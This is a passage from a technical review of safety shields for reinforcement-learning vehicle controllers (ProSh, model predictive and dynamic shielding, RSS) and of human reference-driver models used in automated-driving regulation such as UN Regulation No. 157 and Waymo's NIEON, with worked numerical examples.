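In the junction example, a saturated shield might allow the dangerous action only at the first junction. Heck and colleagues have no algorithm that computes a saturated shield directly. They move towards one by adding permissions step by step, using recorded sequences of states and actions. The shield stays safe throughout, but it may need a very large number of these sequences to become permissive.

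Two other groups give the policy a risk budget. *PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) uses a neural network to estimate the lowest future risk that can follow each action. Suppose that the remaining budget is 1%, the policy proposes an action with an estimated risk of 4%, and another action has no risk. Leaving discounting aside, the shield then takes the safer action 75% of the time, which lowers the average risk to 1%. The shield therefore limits the average risk over many drives but still allows the riskier action in some of them.

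ProSh needs no model of the environment. Its bound on the expected cost depends on the network's accuracy, so the guarantee is weakest early in training. The researchers prove that the shield doesn't rule out the best policy, but only for environments without randomness. At the two junctions, for instance, their formula would give each a budget of 50%, so no policy could always take the dangerous action at one and never at the other.

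*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) lets the policy divide the budget itself. Before the car reaches a junction, the policy can assign 100% to the first and 0% to the second, or the reverse. Both splits average 50%, so the shield can allow every safe policy and block all unsafe ones. This doesn't contradict the impossibility proof, because the policy has to specify its plan for both junctions in advance.

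### Checking that the car can still stop

Model predictive shielding (MPS) divides control between a learned policy and a backup policy (Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues, 2024, *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*). It uses neither the game nor the table of risks. A state is recoverable if the backup policy can bring the vehicle from there to a safe resting state within a fixed number of steps. Before each action, the shield predicts the state that the learned action would lead to and simulates the backup policy from there. If that state is recoverable, the vehicle carries out the learned action. Otherwise it follows the backup policy.

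Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s towards a stopped obstacle 50 m ahead. It makes a decision every half second. Its backup policy brakes at 6 m/s², so the car needs v²/12 metres to stop from speed v, or 33.3 m at 20 m/s. The learned policy keeps proposing to accelerate at 2 m/s².

| Proposed action | Speed afterwards (m/s) | Distance left (m) | Distance needed to stop (m) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
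| Accelerate | 21 | 39.75 | 36.75 | Allowed |
| Accelerate again | 22 | 29.00 | 40.33 | Refused |
| Brake at 6 m/s² instead | 18 | 30.00 | 27.00 | Backup policy |

The shield allows the first acceleration because the car can still stop 3 m short of the obstacle if it brakes from then on. After a second acceleration, the car would hit the obstacle even with full braking, so the shield blocks it and brakes half a second earlier.

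When the car is in a recoverable state, the shield allows the learned action only if it leads to another recoverable state. Otherwise, the shield uses the backup policy, which leads to one by definition. A car that starts in a recoverable state therefore always stays in recoverable states, all of which are safe. This safety proof holds for any learned policy, provided the simulation is accurate.

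MPS also reduces state explosion, because the shield simulates one manoeuvre from one predicted state instead of examining every possible state in advance. The simulation is easy when the obstacle is stopped. In moving traffic, it also has to account for what other drivers might do, such as the car ahead braking hard, which responsibility-sensitive safety assumes.

The check depends on the backup manoeuvre. A swerve might be safe even when the car is too close to an obstacle to stop, but a shield whose only backup is braking prevents the car from getting that close. A better backup policy would make more states recoverable, but the designer would have to show that it works.

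### Finding a better recovery

A fixed backup policy keeps the vehicle safe without regard for its task. In the braking example, it would leave the car standing in front of the obstacle. The learned policy might then propose driving forward again, the shield would refuse, and the car would get nowhere. Banerjee and colleagues measure this problem as recovery regret, the expected return lost by using the backup policy instead of the best action:

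$$RR=\mathbb{E}_{s}\left[I(s)\left(V^*(s)-Q^*(s,\pi_{\text{backup}}(s))\right)\right]$$

This is regret in the learning-theory sense. I(s) is 1 in states where the shield intervenes and 0 elsewhere, V* is the best possible return from the state, and Q* is the return if the vehicle takes the backup action and then acts as well as possible. The average gives more weight to states the vehicle visits often.

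Their method, dynamic model predictive shielding (DMPS), keeps the safety check but replaces the fixed recovery with a planned one. When the shield refuses an action, a planner looks for the sequence of actions that maximizes

$$\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\gamma^i R(s_i,a_i)+\gamma^n Q(s_n,a_n)$$

and keeps the vehicle in recoverable states. The sum is the reward over the next n steps, and Q is the learned estimate of everything after that. In one illustration, a vehicle can pass an obstacle on either side, but one route leads through a puddle that lowers the reward. The puddle lies beyond the planning horizon, and the planner avoids it because the learned estimate accounts for it.

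The planner is a Monte Carlo tree search that samples ten actions at each new state and discards those that would lead to an unrecoverable state. The vehicle carries out only the first action of the best plan, then checks the learned policy's next proposal. If the planner finds no plan, the vehicle uses the fixed backup, so a poor search can reduce the reward without making the vehicle less safe.

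In the braking example, after the first acceleration, the planner could choose to brake at anywhere from about 4.2 to 6 m/s². It could also start steering around the obstacle, as long as the car could still brake to a stop without hitting it. It couldn't choose a last-moment swerve, because the states leading up to the swerve wouldn't be recoverable.

Planning also helps the learned policy during training. The program records each refused proposal and its replacement, much as the regret-based supervisor did, so the policy learns from recoveries that make progress and not only from stops.

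### The theorem on lost reward

Banerjee and colleagues prove that, with enough search, the recovery regret shrinks in proportion to γⁿ, where n is the number of steps planned ahead. The main step is a bound on the return lost in any single recovery:

$$0\le V^*(s)-Q^*(s,a)\le 2B\gamma^n+\varepsilon_m$$

B is the largest error of the learned estimate among the states that the vehicle could reach in n steps. ε_m is the gap between how the planner scores the plan it chooses after m samples and the highest score it could give any plan, and it approaches zero as m grows. The factor of 2 appears because the planner can overestimate its own plan by up to Bγⁿ and underestimate the best plan by as much.

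The regret shrinks exponentially as the planning horizon grows, but slowly over realistic horizons. With γ = 0.95, planning five steps ahead reduces the first term by only 23%, and reducing it by 90% takes 45 steps. At five steps, a more accurate learned estimate could help more than a longer search.

The proof also assumes that the planner is allowed to choose the best plan. If the best recovery is a swerve through states from which braking alone would fail, the planner excludes it. The theorem therefore bounds only the reward lost by searching imperfectly among recoverable states, and leaves out any loss that arises because the backup policy makes too few states recoverable.

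### Results with moving obstacles

Banerjee and colleagues tested DMPS on 13 simulated tasks, planning five steps ahead. In five, nothing but the vehicle moved, and neither DMPS nor ordinary MPS had to intervene after training. The other eight combined four courses with two kinds of vehicle, one that could accelerate in any direction and one that steered with two separately driven wheels. On one course, obstacles moved in small circles along the route. On the others, the vehicle had to pass through openings in one or two rotating walls to reach a goal at the centre.

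The table gives averages over five training runs.

| Course | Vehicle | Interventions per episode, MPS → DMPS | Return, MPS → DMPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving obstacles | Any direction | 144.1 → 9.3 | −1.3 → 13.2 |
| One wall | Any direction | 0.2 → 0.1 | 11.6 → 11.6 |
| Two walls | Any direction | 28.3 → 4.5 | 11.5 → 12.7 |
| Two thick walls | Any direction | 239.8 → 24.2 | −0.9 → 13.0 |
| Moving obstacles | Two-wheeled | 144.9 → 105.2 | 6.3 → 7.4 |
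| One wall | Two-wheeled | 7.4 → 3.1 | 11.4 → 11.5 |
| Two walls | Two-wheeled | 52.5 → 5.5 | 10.9 → 13.1 |
| Two thick walls | Two-wheeled | 106.2 → 18.4 | 8.5 → 13.0 |

DMPS intervened less often than ordinary MPS on every course, although the difference for the two-wheeled vehicle among moving obstacles could be chance. About three quarters of the total gain in return came from the two tasks in which ordinary MPS had a negative return. At the thick walls, the fixed backup kept pushing the vehicle out of the first opening, so most training runs never got past it. In many cases, ordinary MPS intervened more often as training went on, because the policy learned to head straight for the goal and kept approaching the same obstacle.

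The paper's text gives averages of 24.7 interventions for DMPS and 124.1 for MPS, but the individual results average 21.3 and 90.4, which fit the claimed 76% reduction.

They also trained three methods that discourage unsafe behaviour through penalties or cost limits but have no shield. None earned a positive average return on any of the eight tasks. With the penalties, these policies learned to avoid the goal as well as the obstacles, much like the car in Bouton and colleagues' work, which stayed at the junction.

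In the tests, everything moved predictably and the shield had an exact model, an important advantage that DMPS would not have in traffic. Planning also took 0.4 s per step in unoptimized Python, and a car at 20 m/s travels 8 m in that time. Banerjee and colleagues expect faster code and several processor cores to reduce the planning time, and they expect DMPS to extend to random environments, as ordinary MPS already has.

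### Intervening earlier

A shield that intervenes only at the last safe moment can make a vehicle oscillate at the edge of the safe region or get stuck there. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025) addresses this for tasks with a finite number of states, using a shield that intervenes if the policy could lead to an unsafe action within the next N steps. Dyna-Q is a form of Q-learning that also trains on experience simulated by a learned model of the environment.

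The program then makes a temporary copy of the Q values for nearby states and updates it by simulating what would happen with the shield on. Suppose someone moves an obstacle into a robot's usual path. That path still has the highest value at first, but the shield blocks it in the simulation, so its value falls relative to that of a detour. The robot doesn't need many training episodes to learn the new route.

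In the researchers' grid experiments, even a short prediction was sometimes enough to find the best path. Their safety proof assumes that the designer supplies a controller that always has a safe action available. Their proof that the shield also finds the best path requires a complete model, an environment that doesn't change and a prediction long enough to cover every reachable state. None of these conditions holds on a road, so in traffic the method could improve the choice among safe actions but couldn't guarantee the best one.

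### When the model is wrong

The proof applies only to the car as modelled, so a small error in the model can lead to a collision. In the braking example, the shield allows the car to reach 21 m/s when it is 39.75 m from the obstacle. If the road is wet and the car can brake at only 5 m/s², it needs 44.1 m to stop and hits the obstacle at 6.6 m/s. If the brakes work as expected but the car reacts half a second late, it hits the obstacle at 9.5 m/s.

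*Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) extends the game method to delayed observations and tests it on a grid and in the CARLA driving simulator. If an observation is half a second old, the shield has to allow for every state that the vehicle and the traffic could have reached since then. A longer delay adds more possible states, so the shield has to be more cautious.

Cano Córdoba also built probabilistic shields for automated valet parking, using models of the car and a pedestrian. He tested them in a simulated car park and compared them with automatic emergency braking. Valet parking is a promising use for a shield with a detailed model, because a car park limits both the speeds and the number of situations. But if a pedestrian does something unlikely under the model, the true risk may be higher than the shield's estimate.

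Robust shielding deals with uncertain probabilities. Suppose engineers observe 1,000 cases in which the driver behind should brake, and the driver fails to do so in 10 of them. The best estimate is 1%, but a 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%, so a shield that uses 1% may allow too much risk. The shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues uses the worst probabilities consistent with the data. More observations narrow the range and make the shield less restrictive. With high confidence, the vehicle stays within its risk limit from the start of training. In the researchers' experiments, shields that used only the best estimate sometimes exceeded the limit.

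This is a good reply to the objection that nobody knows the exact probabilities, but it doesn't remove the need for a good model. The data have to come from the environment where the vehicle will drive, and the states have to include whatever affects the outcome. If the model leaves out distraction, more data will only give a precise average that is wrong for distracted drivers.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026) do without a model of how the environment changes. They start from rules that estimate whether the next action is safe. These rules can miss a danger that develops later, as when a car speeds up towards a green light and can't stop once it turns red. Their program therefore learns the safety of whole manoeuvres, known as options in reinforcement learning. It multiplies the safety probabilities of all the actions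 in a manoeuvre and averages the result over the ways the manoeuvre might unfold.

The shield then multiplies the policy's probability of choosing each manoeuvre by the manoeuvre's estimated safety and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a policy overtakes 80% of the time and follows 20% of the time, and the estimated safety is 50% for overtaking and 99% for following. The shield lowers the share of overtaking only to 67%, which is still too often for a manoeuvre with a 50% chance of failure.

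Ascari and colleagues tested the method on simple city maps, where the vehicle had to avoid pedestrians near a school during school hours. Each manoeuvre took the vehicle to the next crossing in one direction. On the larger map, when the program learned the safety estimates along with the policy, it committed 87% fewer violations than an unshielded policy that chose among the same manoeuvres, and 83% fewer than one trained under a cost limit. When it learned the estimates beforehand, violations fell almost to zero. The researchers assumed correct rules and perfect sensors, so the program had to learn how a manoeuvre unfolds but not whether a pedestrian was there.

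## Human reference drivers as the measure of safe driving

A reference driver is a simulated human who sets the safety standard for an automated vehicle, which has to avoid every collision that this driver would have avoided. Changing the driver's reaction time by a few tenths of a second can therefore change whether a crash counts against the vehicle. The regret-based supervisor, by contrast, uses a driver model to predict what other people will do, and TreeIRL's scorer uses one as a pattern to imitate.

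### The two drivers in UN Regulation No. 157

UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car on motorways at up to 130 km/h. It entered into force on 22 January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations treaty register. The text amended in 2023 by the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) sets some requirements without referring to human ability, such as that the car must be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle from any speed at which the system may operate. For conditions without a specific rule, the system must perform at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver".

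An annex offers two models of this driver as guidance. Both divide dangerous scenes into preventable and unpreventable ones and cover three situations: another car cuts in, the car ahead moves out of the lane and reveals an obstacle, or the car ahead brakes suddenly. In both models, the driver can brake but not steer.

The regulation calls them "Performance model 1" and "Performance model 2". The first works with fixed thresholds, so "threshold model" is a more descriptive name. In a cut-in, it works as follows:

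- The driver notices the cut-in when the centre of the other car is more than 0.375 m from the centre of its lane. Anything less counts as normal wandering.
- The driver takes 0.4 s to judge the risk and another 0.75 s to start braking.
- The braking rises over 0.6 s to 0.774 g, or 7.6 m/s².
- The driver brakes only if the time-to-collision is below 2 s.

The second is the Fuzzy Safety Model. It checks whether the other car is moving sideways fast enough to reach the ego vehicle's path before the ego vehicle has passed it, rather than waiting for the car to leave a fixed zone. If so, it compares the gap with a safe distance and an unsafe one. The model is called fuzzy because it grades the gap between these two distances, braking harder the closer the gap is to the unsafe one. The driver brakes at up to 4 m/s² when the gap is merely too short and at 4 to 6 m/s² when a collision is imminent,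 both after a reaction time of 0.75 s.

### One cut-in, three answers

Suppose an automated car is travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h). A car in the next lane, 22 m ahead and travelling at 15 m/s, starts to move over at a steady 1 m/s. The lanes are 3.5 m wide and the cars 1.8 m wide. With the regulation's parameters, the threshold model gives this sequence:

| Time (s) | Event | Gap (m) |
|---|---|---|
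| 0 | The other car starts to move over | 22.0 |
| 0.375 | Its centre leaves the wandering zone | 18.3 |
| 0.775 | The driver has judged the risk | 14.3 |
| 1.525 | Braking begins | 6.8 |
| 2.125 | Braking reaches full strength | 1.2 |
| 2.3 | Collision at 6.4 m/s | 0 |

Once braking begins, the driver needs 9.5 m to match the other car's speed but has only 6.8 m left, so the crash counts as unpreventable. It would count as preventable if the initial gap had been at least 24.7 m.

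The Fuzzy Safety Model detects the risk as soon as the sideways movement begins, because at these speeds it treats any gap below about 85 m as too short. Its driver starts braking after 0.75 s, with 14.5 m left. Braking at only 4 m/s² takes 14.1 m, so the model classifies the same crash as preventable.

The regulation also has a binding rule for cut-ins, which applies if the other car keeps a steady speed and its sideways movement has been visible for long enough. The automated car must avoid the collision if

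$$TTC > \frac{v_{rel}}{2\times 6\ \text{m/s}^2}+0.35\ \text{s}$$

where v_rel is the closing speed and TTC is the time-to-collision when the other car's front tyre is 0.3 m over the lane marking. The first term allows for braking at 6 m/s², and the second for a delay much shorter than a human's. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the limit is 1.18 s. In this scene, the tyre reaches that point after about 1.15 s, when the time-to-collision is 1.05 s, so the rule doesn't require the car to avoid the crash. It would if the starting gap had been more than about 23.3 m.

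These answers differ by only a few metres, but the difference matters for approval. An automated car that crashes in this scene satisfies the binding rule and does no worse than the threshold model, but does worse than the Fuzzy Safety Model. Under the annex, automated systems are expected to prevent some crashes that it classes as unpreventable for humans.

At first, little evidence supported the parameters. When the working party for automated vehicles adopted the draft in 2020, it decided that data still had to be collected to determine the driver model, according to a UNECE session report. The amended regulation lists the threshold model's parameters but not their origin, although the Japanese car makers' association has published some background.

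### Comparison with drivers in near-crashes

Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, tested both models on 38 real near-crashes in which another car cut in. The recordings come from an American study that put cameras and sensors in the cars of more than 3,000 volunteers. The researchers reconstructed each scene, removed the human driver's braking and let each model react instead. The other car always followed its recorded path.

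With no reaction at all, 24 of the 38 scenes ended in a collision. The human drivers had avoided all of them.

| | Threshold model | Fuzzy Safety Model |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes in which the model braked | 34 | 38 |
| Braked later than the human | 27 | 10 or fewer |
| Median difference from the human | 0.5 s later | 0.7 s earlier |
| Collisions | 3 | 0 |

All three collisions occurred when the other car moved over quickly. The threshold model brakes 1.15 s after the other car leaves the wandering zone, however urgent the situation is. A car moving sideways at 2 m/s covers 2.3 m in that time and is in the ego vehicle's path when braking begins. At the median, human drivers braked when the other car was still 0.23 m short of the lane marking, while the threshold model braked when the car was 0.24 m past the marking.

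How serious this is depends on how good the human drivers were. Two thirds of them were under 35, and Olleja and colleagues suspect that they drove no better than average. Leaving out scenes with distracted drivers would have favoured good drivers, but the study also left out the least critical scenes, some of which may have stayed that way because the driver reacted early. It excluded crashes too, though these made up only 3 of the original 685 events. If the drivers were about average, a competent and careful driver should brake earlier than they did. The threshold model brakes later, so it would fail as a model of such a driver, at least in fast cut-ins.

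The Fuzzy Safety Model's early braking is partly excusable by the same reasoning, since braking 0.7 s earlier than an average driver could simply be careful driving. But in five scenes it braked more than 2 s earlier than the human, and in one it reacted to a car that was still two lanes away. The sample can't be used to estimate how often the model brakes unnecessarily, because every scene in it turned into a cut-in. Its developers had already tested it on recordings of ordinary German motorway traffic, where it often braked for cars that never crossed the lane marking.

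If a reference driver reacts too slowly, regulators could approve a vehicle that crashes where a person wouldn't. If it brakes as soon as another car drifts slightly, it may avoid crashes that no real driver could have avoided, and the vehicle would then have to meet a standard that no human meets. A vehicle designed to brake that early could also annoy its passengers and surprise the drivers behind. Olleja and colleagues recommend adding a measure of urgency, such as the other car's sideways speed, and validating the models on both crashes and near-crashes.

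### Waymo's attentive driver

Waymo, the robotaxi company, built a reference driver called NIEON (non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict), whose reaction time depends on the situation. In this model, drivers react to surprise. For example, a driver expects the car in the next lane to stay there, and reacts once enough evidence contradicts that expectation.

*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes the response time as a linear function of the ramp-up time, which is roughly how long the evidence takes to build up:

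$$t_{response}=c+m\,t_{ramp\text{-}up}$$

Researchers fit the line to the reactions of human drivers who were looking at the road when the conflict arose. With made-up values of c = 0.4 s and m = 0.7, the response to a sudden swerve with a ramp-up time of 0.5 s comes after 0.75 s, and the response to a slow drift that takes 2 s to become obvious comes after 1.8 s. The threshold model would apply the same delay to both once its boundary was crossed.

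Lowering c makes the reference driver react faster in every situation. Waymo adjusts c to set how strict the test is, and compares this to choosing a different percentile of the human population. In the cut-in above, where the closing speed is 10 m/s, a reference driver who reacts 0.2 s faster has 2 m more to brake.

Waymo's collision avoidance tests cover only conflicts that another road user starts and the automated car has to respond to. Waymo compares its system with NIEON on the number of collisions and the number that would cause injury. Waymo combines these tests with other methods before it approves its software.

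Waymo also applied NIEON to reconstructions of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. In its 2022 results, the attentive driver would have prevented 62.5% of the collisions and reduced the risk of serious injury by 84%. Waymo's automated driver would have prevented 75% and reduced the risk by 93%.

The result for the human model may be the more interesting one. More than a third of the collisions would still have happened with a sober driver whose eyes were on the road, so a vehicle can match the reference and still be involved in fatal crashes. Waymo's system prevented more collisions than the human model, but the difference was one collision in eight, from a small set of crashes. Waymo also built the reference driver, chose its settings and tested its own software against it, so an independent test, with the strictness of the reference fixed beforehand, would be much better evidence. The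 comparison is still far more demanding than one with the drivers who actually crashed, because the set contains only collisions that those drivers failed to prevent.

### Distances from assumed reasonable behaviour

Cao and colleagues used responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS) to decide when their safeguard could intervene. RSS starts from assumptions about how hard road users can reasonably be expected to brake and accelerate, and derives the distance a car has to keep. It doesn't simulate what a person would do. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed it at Mobileye, in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, as a transparent mathematical standard that every automated car could be required to meet.

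For a car at speed v_r following another at speed v_f, the minimum distance is

$$d_{min}=\left[v_r\rho+\tfrac12 a\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+a\rho)^2}{2b_{min}}-\frac{v_f^2}{2b_{max}}\right]_+$$

The formula assumes the worst case within these limits. The car in front suddenly brakes at b_max. During the reaction time ρ, the car behind is still accelerating at a, and after that it brakes at b_min or harder. The first three terms add up to the stopping distance of the car behind, and the last is the stopping distance of the car in front. The plus sign means that a negative result counts as zero.

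In the overtaking scene from the first section, the ego vehicle travels at 20 m/s and the car 30 m ahead at 15 m/s. With ρ = 0.75 s, a = 2 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 7 m/s², the required distance is 15 + 0.6 + 57.8 − 16.1 = 57.3 m, nearly twice the actual gap. If the ego vehicle can be relied on to brake at 6 m/s² instead of 4, the required distance drops to 38 m.

The Fuzzy Safety Model uses nearly the same formula for its safe distance, but leaves out the acceleration during the reaction time and adds a 2 m margin. This is why it classifies so many ordinary gaps as too short.

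The advantage of RSS is that its safety claim can be proved. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, explains that it is more a way to break safety down into conditions a program can check than a method of driving, and that collision avoidance follows from these conditions as a theorem. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses the theorem prover KeYmaera X to give a machine-checked proof for cars following one another in a lane. It also translates the verified model into Python, preserving the proof, so the code can be tested in a simulator.

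No theorem can show that the assumed values are right. A car in front that hits a fallen tree decelerates much faster than 7 m/s², and on ice the car behind can't brake at 4 m/s². Larger safety margins would cover more such cases, but they would require longer following distances, and other drivers would keep moving into the gaps. According to *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), RSS would lead to zero accidents if every car followed its rules, and is meant to separate acceptable assertive driving from unacceptable aggressive driving. The paper calls this distinction social because it depends on what a particular society accepts. Somebody therefore still has to decide how people ought to drive, although RSS expresses that decision in a few numbers that anyone can inspect.

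### Which human should set the standard

The lowest of the proposed standards is the average driver. If automated cars crash even slightly less often than the cars they replace, fewer people die. But the average includes drivers who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone, so a car that beats it could still react worse than the sober, attentive driver it replaced.

NIEON and Regulation No. 157 are both based on a stricter standard, an attentive driver. This driver must be both careful and competent, and the two can conflict. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), a survey, interprets "careful" as recognizing risks in time and "competent" as handling the vehicle well, which shows mostly in critical situations. It adds that a driver who is too careful makes the vehicle less useful for transport. The threshold model brakes harder than the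 Fuzzy Safety Model but detects danger later, so it is arguably more competent but less careful.

A sensible compromise is to use the attentive driver as the minimum standard for an automated car and demand more wherever the technology clearly allows it. Regulation No. 157 does roughly this, and some of its duties apply whether or not a human could fulfil them. There is a reasonable case for the strictest standard, which would require the car to be better than any human, because a machine doesn't get tired and can watch every direction at once. But that standard would be hard to apply as a general rule, because somebody would have to establish what the best possible driver could do in every scene. It could also delay cars that would already prevent many deaths.

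If the test begins only when the danger does, all these standards can miss the careless driving that led up to it. A reference driver who takes over in the middle of a scene starts with the automated car's speed and following distance. If the car was following too closely, the reference driver may crash too, and the crash counts as unpreventable even though a careful person would never have been that close. *Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving* (Reddy, Nassif and colleagues, 2024) makes the related criticism that scenario tests concentrate on avoiding collisions and lack a comprehensive way to assess good driving. It proposes a framework that covers both single scenes and a vehicle's overall behaviour, including after it goes on sale.

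It is unclear whether common human habits should count as safe. People often follow each other closely, but Regulation No. 157 sets its own minimum distance. At 60 km/h, a car must keep 1.6 s, or 26.7 m, behind the vehicle ahead. At the same speed, RSS requires 34.5 m with the first set of parameters above and 20.7 m with the stronger braking. Whether the regulation's distance is long enough under RSS therefore depends on how hard the car is expected to brake.

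Lane changes show the same thing. Under the regulation, the automated car must aim not to make an approaching driver brake, but it may cause braking of up to 3 m/s² if traffic makes this necessary. In that case, in the overtaking scene with a car approaching from behind at 25 m/s, the ego vehicle could pull out with a gap of about 26 to 31 m, depending on how long its sensors have had that car in view. MOBIL, with the "normal" driver from the first section, would require about 64 m. Many drivers would consider the shorter gap rude, but a car that always waited for 64 m might never leave its lane in dense traffic.

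The standard should allow some of this assertiveness. It shouldn't accept a habit as safe just because it is common, since most drivers who follow too closely don't crash on most days. Crash data could help distinguish harmless habits from dangerous ones, whereas a model that only imitates people reproduces both.

### The legal standard in late 2026

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the British government to publish safety principles under which authorised vehicles will achieve a level of safety "equivalent to, or higher than, that of careful and competent human drivers". The principles must also aim to make Britain's roads safer than they would be without these vehicles. Because this second requirement compares the roads with and without automated vehicles, its baseline includes the bad drivers that the first leaves out.

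The UN is introducing a similar standard for automated driving in general, not just lane keeping. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, the draft's central principle is that a system must pose no unreasonable risk and drive at least as well as a competent and careful human. Manufacturers will also have to submit a safety case, show that their simulations are credible and monitor their vehicles after sale. The UN's vehicle standards forum approved the rules in June 2026.

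The UN's new rules for driverless vehicles are not yet binding. In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, UN News (2026) expected them to enter into force in about a month, but the treaty procedure for the UN regulation takes longer. In a notice dated 30 July 2026, the United Nations (2026) gave the countries party to the agreement six months to object to the draft regulation, provisionally numbered 185. It will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of those countries object, so it can't enter into force before the end of January 2027.

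The practical meaning of "competent and careful" is also still under discussion. *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), a UK proposal from May, would have manufacturers explain how they determine and apply the standard, taking national differences into account. They could use a reference driver or an approach based on the vehicle's behaviour. This flexibility makes sense while existing driver models are so imperfect. But it would also let a manufacturer pick a model that its vehicle can outperform, so an approval authority would have to check the reference driver as carefully as the vehicle.

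The official guidance will probably arrive after the regulation. UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) is due to go to the vehicle standards forum for consideration in November 2026 and could be adopted in March 2027.

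## What the cases have in common and what has been verified

In each of the seven cases, safety depends on something other than the learned policy, and on assumptions about how everything around the vehicle moves. The table lists these assumptions and the evidence for each case.

| Case | Where the safety check sits | Assumed driver model | Proved | Only tested | Did the test traffic obey the model? |
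|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regret-based supervisor | After the policy | Regret formula fitted to one person | Nothing | Collisions in one simulated scene | Yes, with the same constants |
| Search-based safeguard | After the policy | IDM and MOBIL with estimated parameters | Nothing | Collisions and interventions in simulation | Yes, but the search had to estimate the parameters |
| Guided search for a lorry | Before the search, which receives only permitted actions | IDM and MOBIL with estimated parameters | Nothing | Speed and reaching the exit in simulation | Yes, but the search had to estimate the parameters |
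| TreeIRL | Inside the search, as a penalty | Predicted paths that don't react to the ego vehicle | Nothing | Collisions in simulation, takeovers on public roads | Partly in replayed traffic, not on the road |
| Tree search with a CVaR limit | Inside the search, as a penalty | The planner's generative model, in one version with a margin for error | A bound on the worst outcomes, though the proof is open to doubt | Reward and cost in simulation | Probably, since the cars followed the IDM |
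| Shield with a backup manoeuvre | After the policy | Exact simulation of moving obstacles | The vehicle always stays in recoverable states | Return and interventions in simulation | Yes, exactly |
| Reference drivers in Regulation No. 157 | Outside the vehicle, in the approval test | A competent driver who can only brake | Nothing | Reactions in 38 real near-crashes | No, the scenes came from recordings |

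Of the seven cases, the two with proofs ran only in simulators, and TreeIRL, the only one that drove on public roads, has no proof. Where the simulated traffic followed the same driver model as the safety check, the results also can't reveal errors in that model.

### Five separate claims

To call a driving system of this kind safe is to make at least five claims:

- The check is correct for its model.
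- The model covers what real drivers do.
- The sensors report the situation correctly.
- The search or check finishes in time.
- The fallback manoeuvre remains available.

A safety proof usually covers only the correctness of the check, but safety also depends on the driver model, the sensors, the timing and the fallback. The chance that at least one of these five fails during a drive is at most the sum of their separate chances. Suppose a proof rules out errors in the check, while the driver model fails in 5 of every 100,000 drives, the sensors in 3, and the timing and the fallback in 1 each. The chance of any failure is then at most 10 in 100,000, and a better proof of the check wouldn't lower that limit.

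Whether the check is correct is a mathematical question that several methods can answer. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) describes two. Probabilistic model checking examines every state and path of a model with discrete states, while automated theorem proving derives the safety property from the model's assumptions. Both can show that the model contains no violations, but if a theorem prover finds no proof, the question remains open. Both methods are difficult to apply to large models, so engineers often simplify the model or check only parts of it.

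Only observations of real drivers can support the claim that a model covers their behavior. The robust shields of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues go furthest here, since their guarantee rests on observed data. They need data only on the transitions that matter for the safety rule. But the data can come from a simulator as well as from earlier drives, and with simulated data the stated confidence applies only to the simulator.

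It is also hard to write down which behaviour the model should cover. Engineers limit the problem by defining an operational design domain, the conditions in which a system is meant to work. In *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021), Zhang, Tao and colleagues reviewed 86 papers and knew of no method that defines such a domain completely. So if a car crashes because another driver did something strange, it may be unclear whether the system failed or had left its domain.

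**Sensors.** Engineers can measure how often sensors are wrong, and a check can allow for errors up to a certain size. In the braking example from the section on shields, the car had 3 m to spare after its first acceleration. If the sensors had placed the obstacle 4 m too far away, the check would still have allowed that acceleration, and the car would have hit the obstacle at about 3.5 m/s.

Not every sensor error is dangerous. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a camera that misses the vehicle ahead for one frame because of sudden glare. The software that tracks objects over time will very likely fill the gap. An error causes harm only if later stages like this one fail to correct it and it occurs in a situation where it matters. Harmful errors are therefore much rarer than errors overall, but their rate is also much harder to measure.

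**Timing.** The average time per decision is the wrong measure because it doesn't show how often a program is late. At ten decisions per second, a program that overruns in 1% of its decisions is late about once every ten seconds. Measurements can show that overruns are rare on a given computer, but a design that doesn't depend on the search finishing is safer. If the car has a checked backup manoeuvre ready and starts it whenever the search is late, only the short check has to finish in time.

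The proof for model predictive shielding shows that the car in the model can always fall back on braking to a stop. A real car also needs working brakes and enough grip. Zhang and colleagues distinguish functional safety, which deals with malfunctions such as hardware faults, from "safety of the intended functionality", which deals with systems that work as designed but whose design is inadequate for the situation. A broken brake line falls under the first, and a backup manoeuvre designed only for dry roads falls under the second.

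### A correct check that fails

Suppose an automated car follows another car on a motorway, both at 25 m/s. Its only check is the RSS distance formula from the previous section, which assumes that the car ahead stays in its lane and never brakes harder than 7 m/s². If the automated car has a reaction time of 0.75 s, may accelerate at up to 2 m/s² during that time and then brakes at 6 m/s², the required distance is 33.2 m, and the car keeps exactly that distance. It can then avoid hitting the car ahead, however suddenly that car brakes within the 7 m/s² limit.

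Now the driver ahead notices a broken-down car 25 m away and swerves around it. The automated car is 62.7 m from the obstacle, including 4.5 m for the length of the swerving car. It travels 18.8 m before it starts to brake and needs another 52.1 m to stop, or 70.8 m in total. It hits the broken-down car at about 10 m/s, even if its sensors detect the obstacle as soon as the swerve begins.

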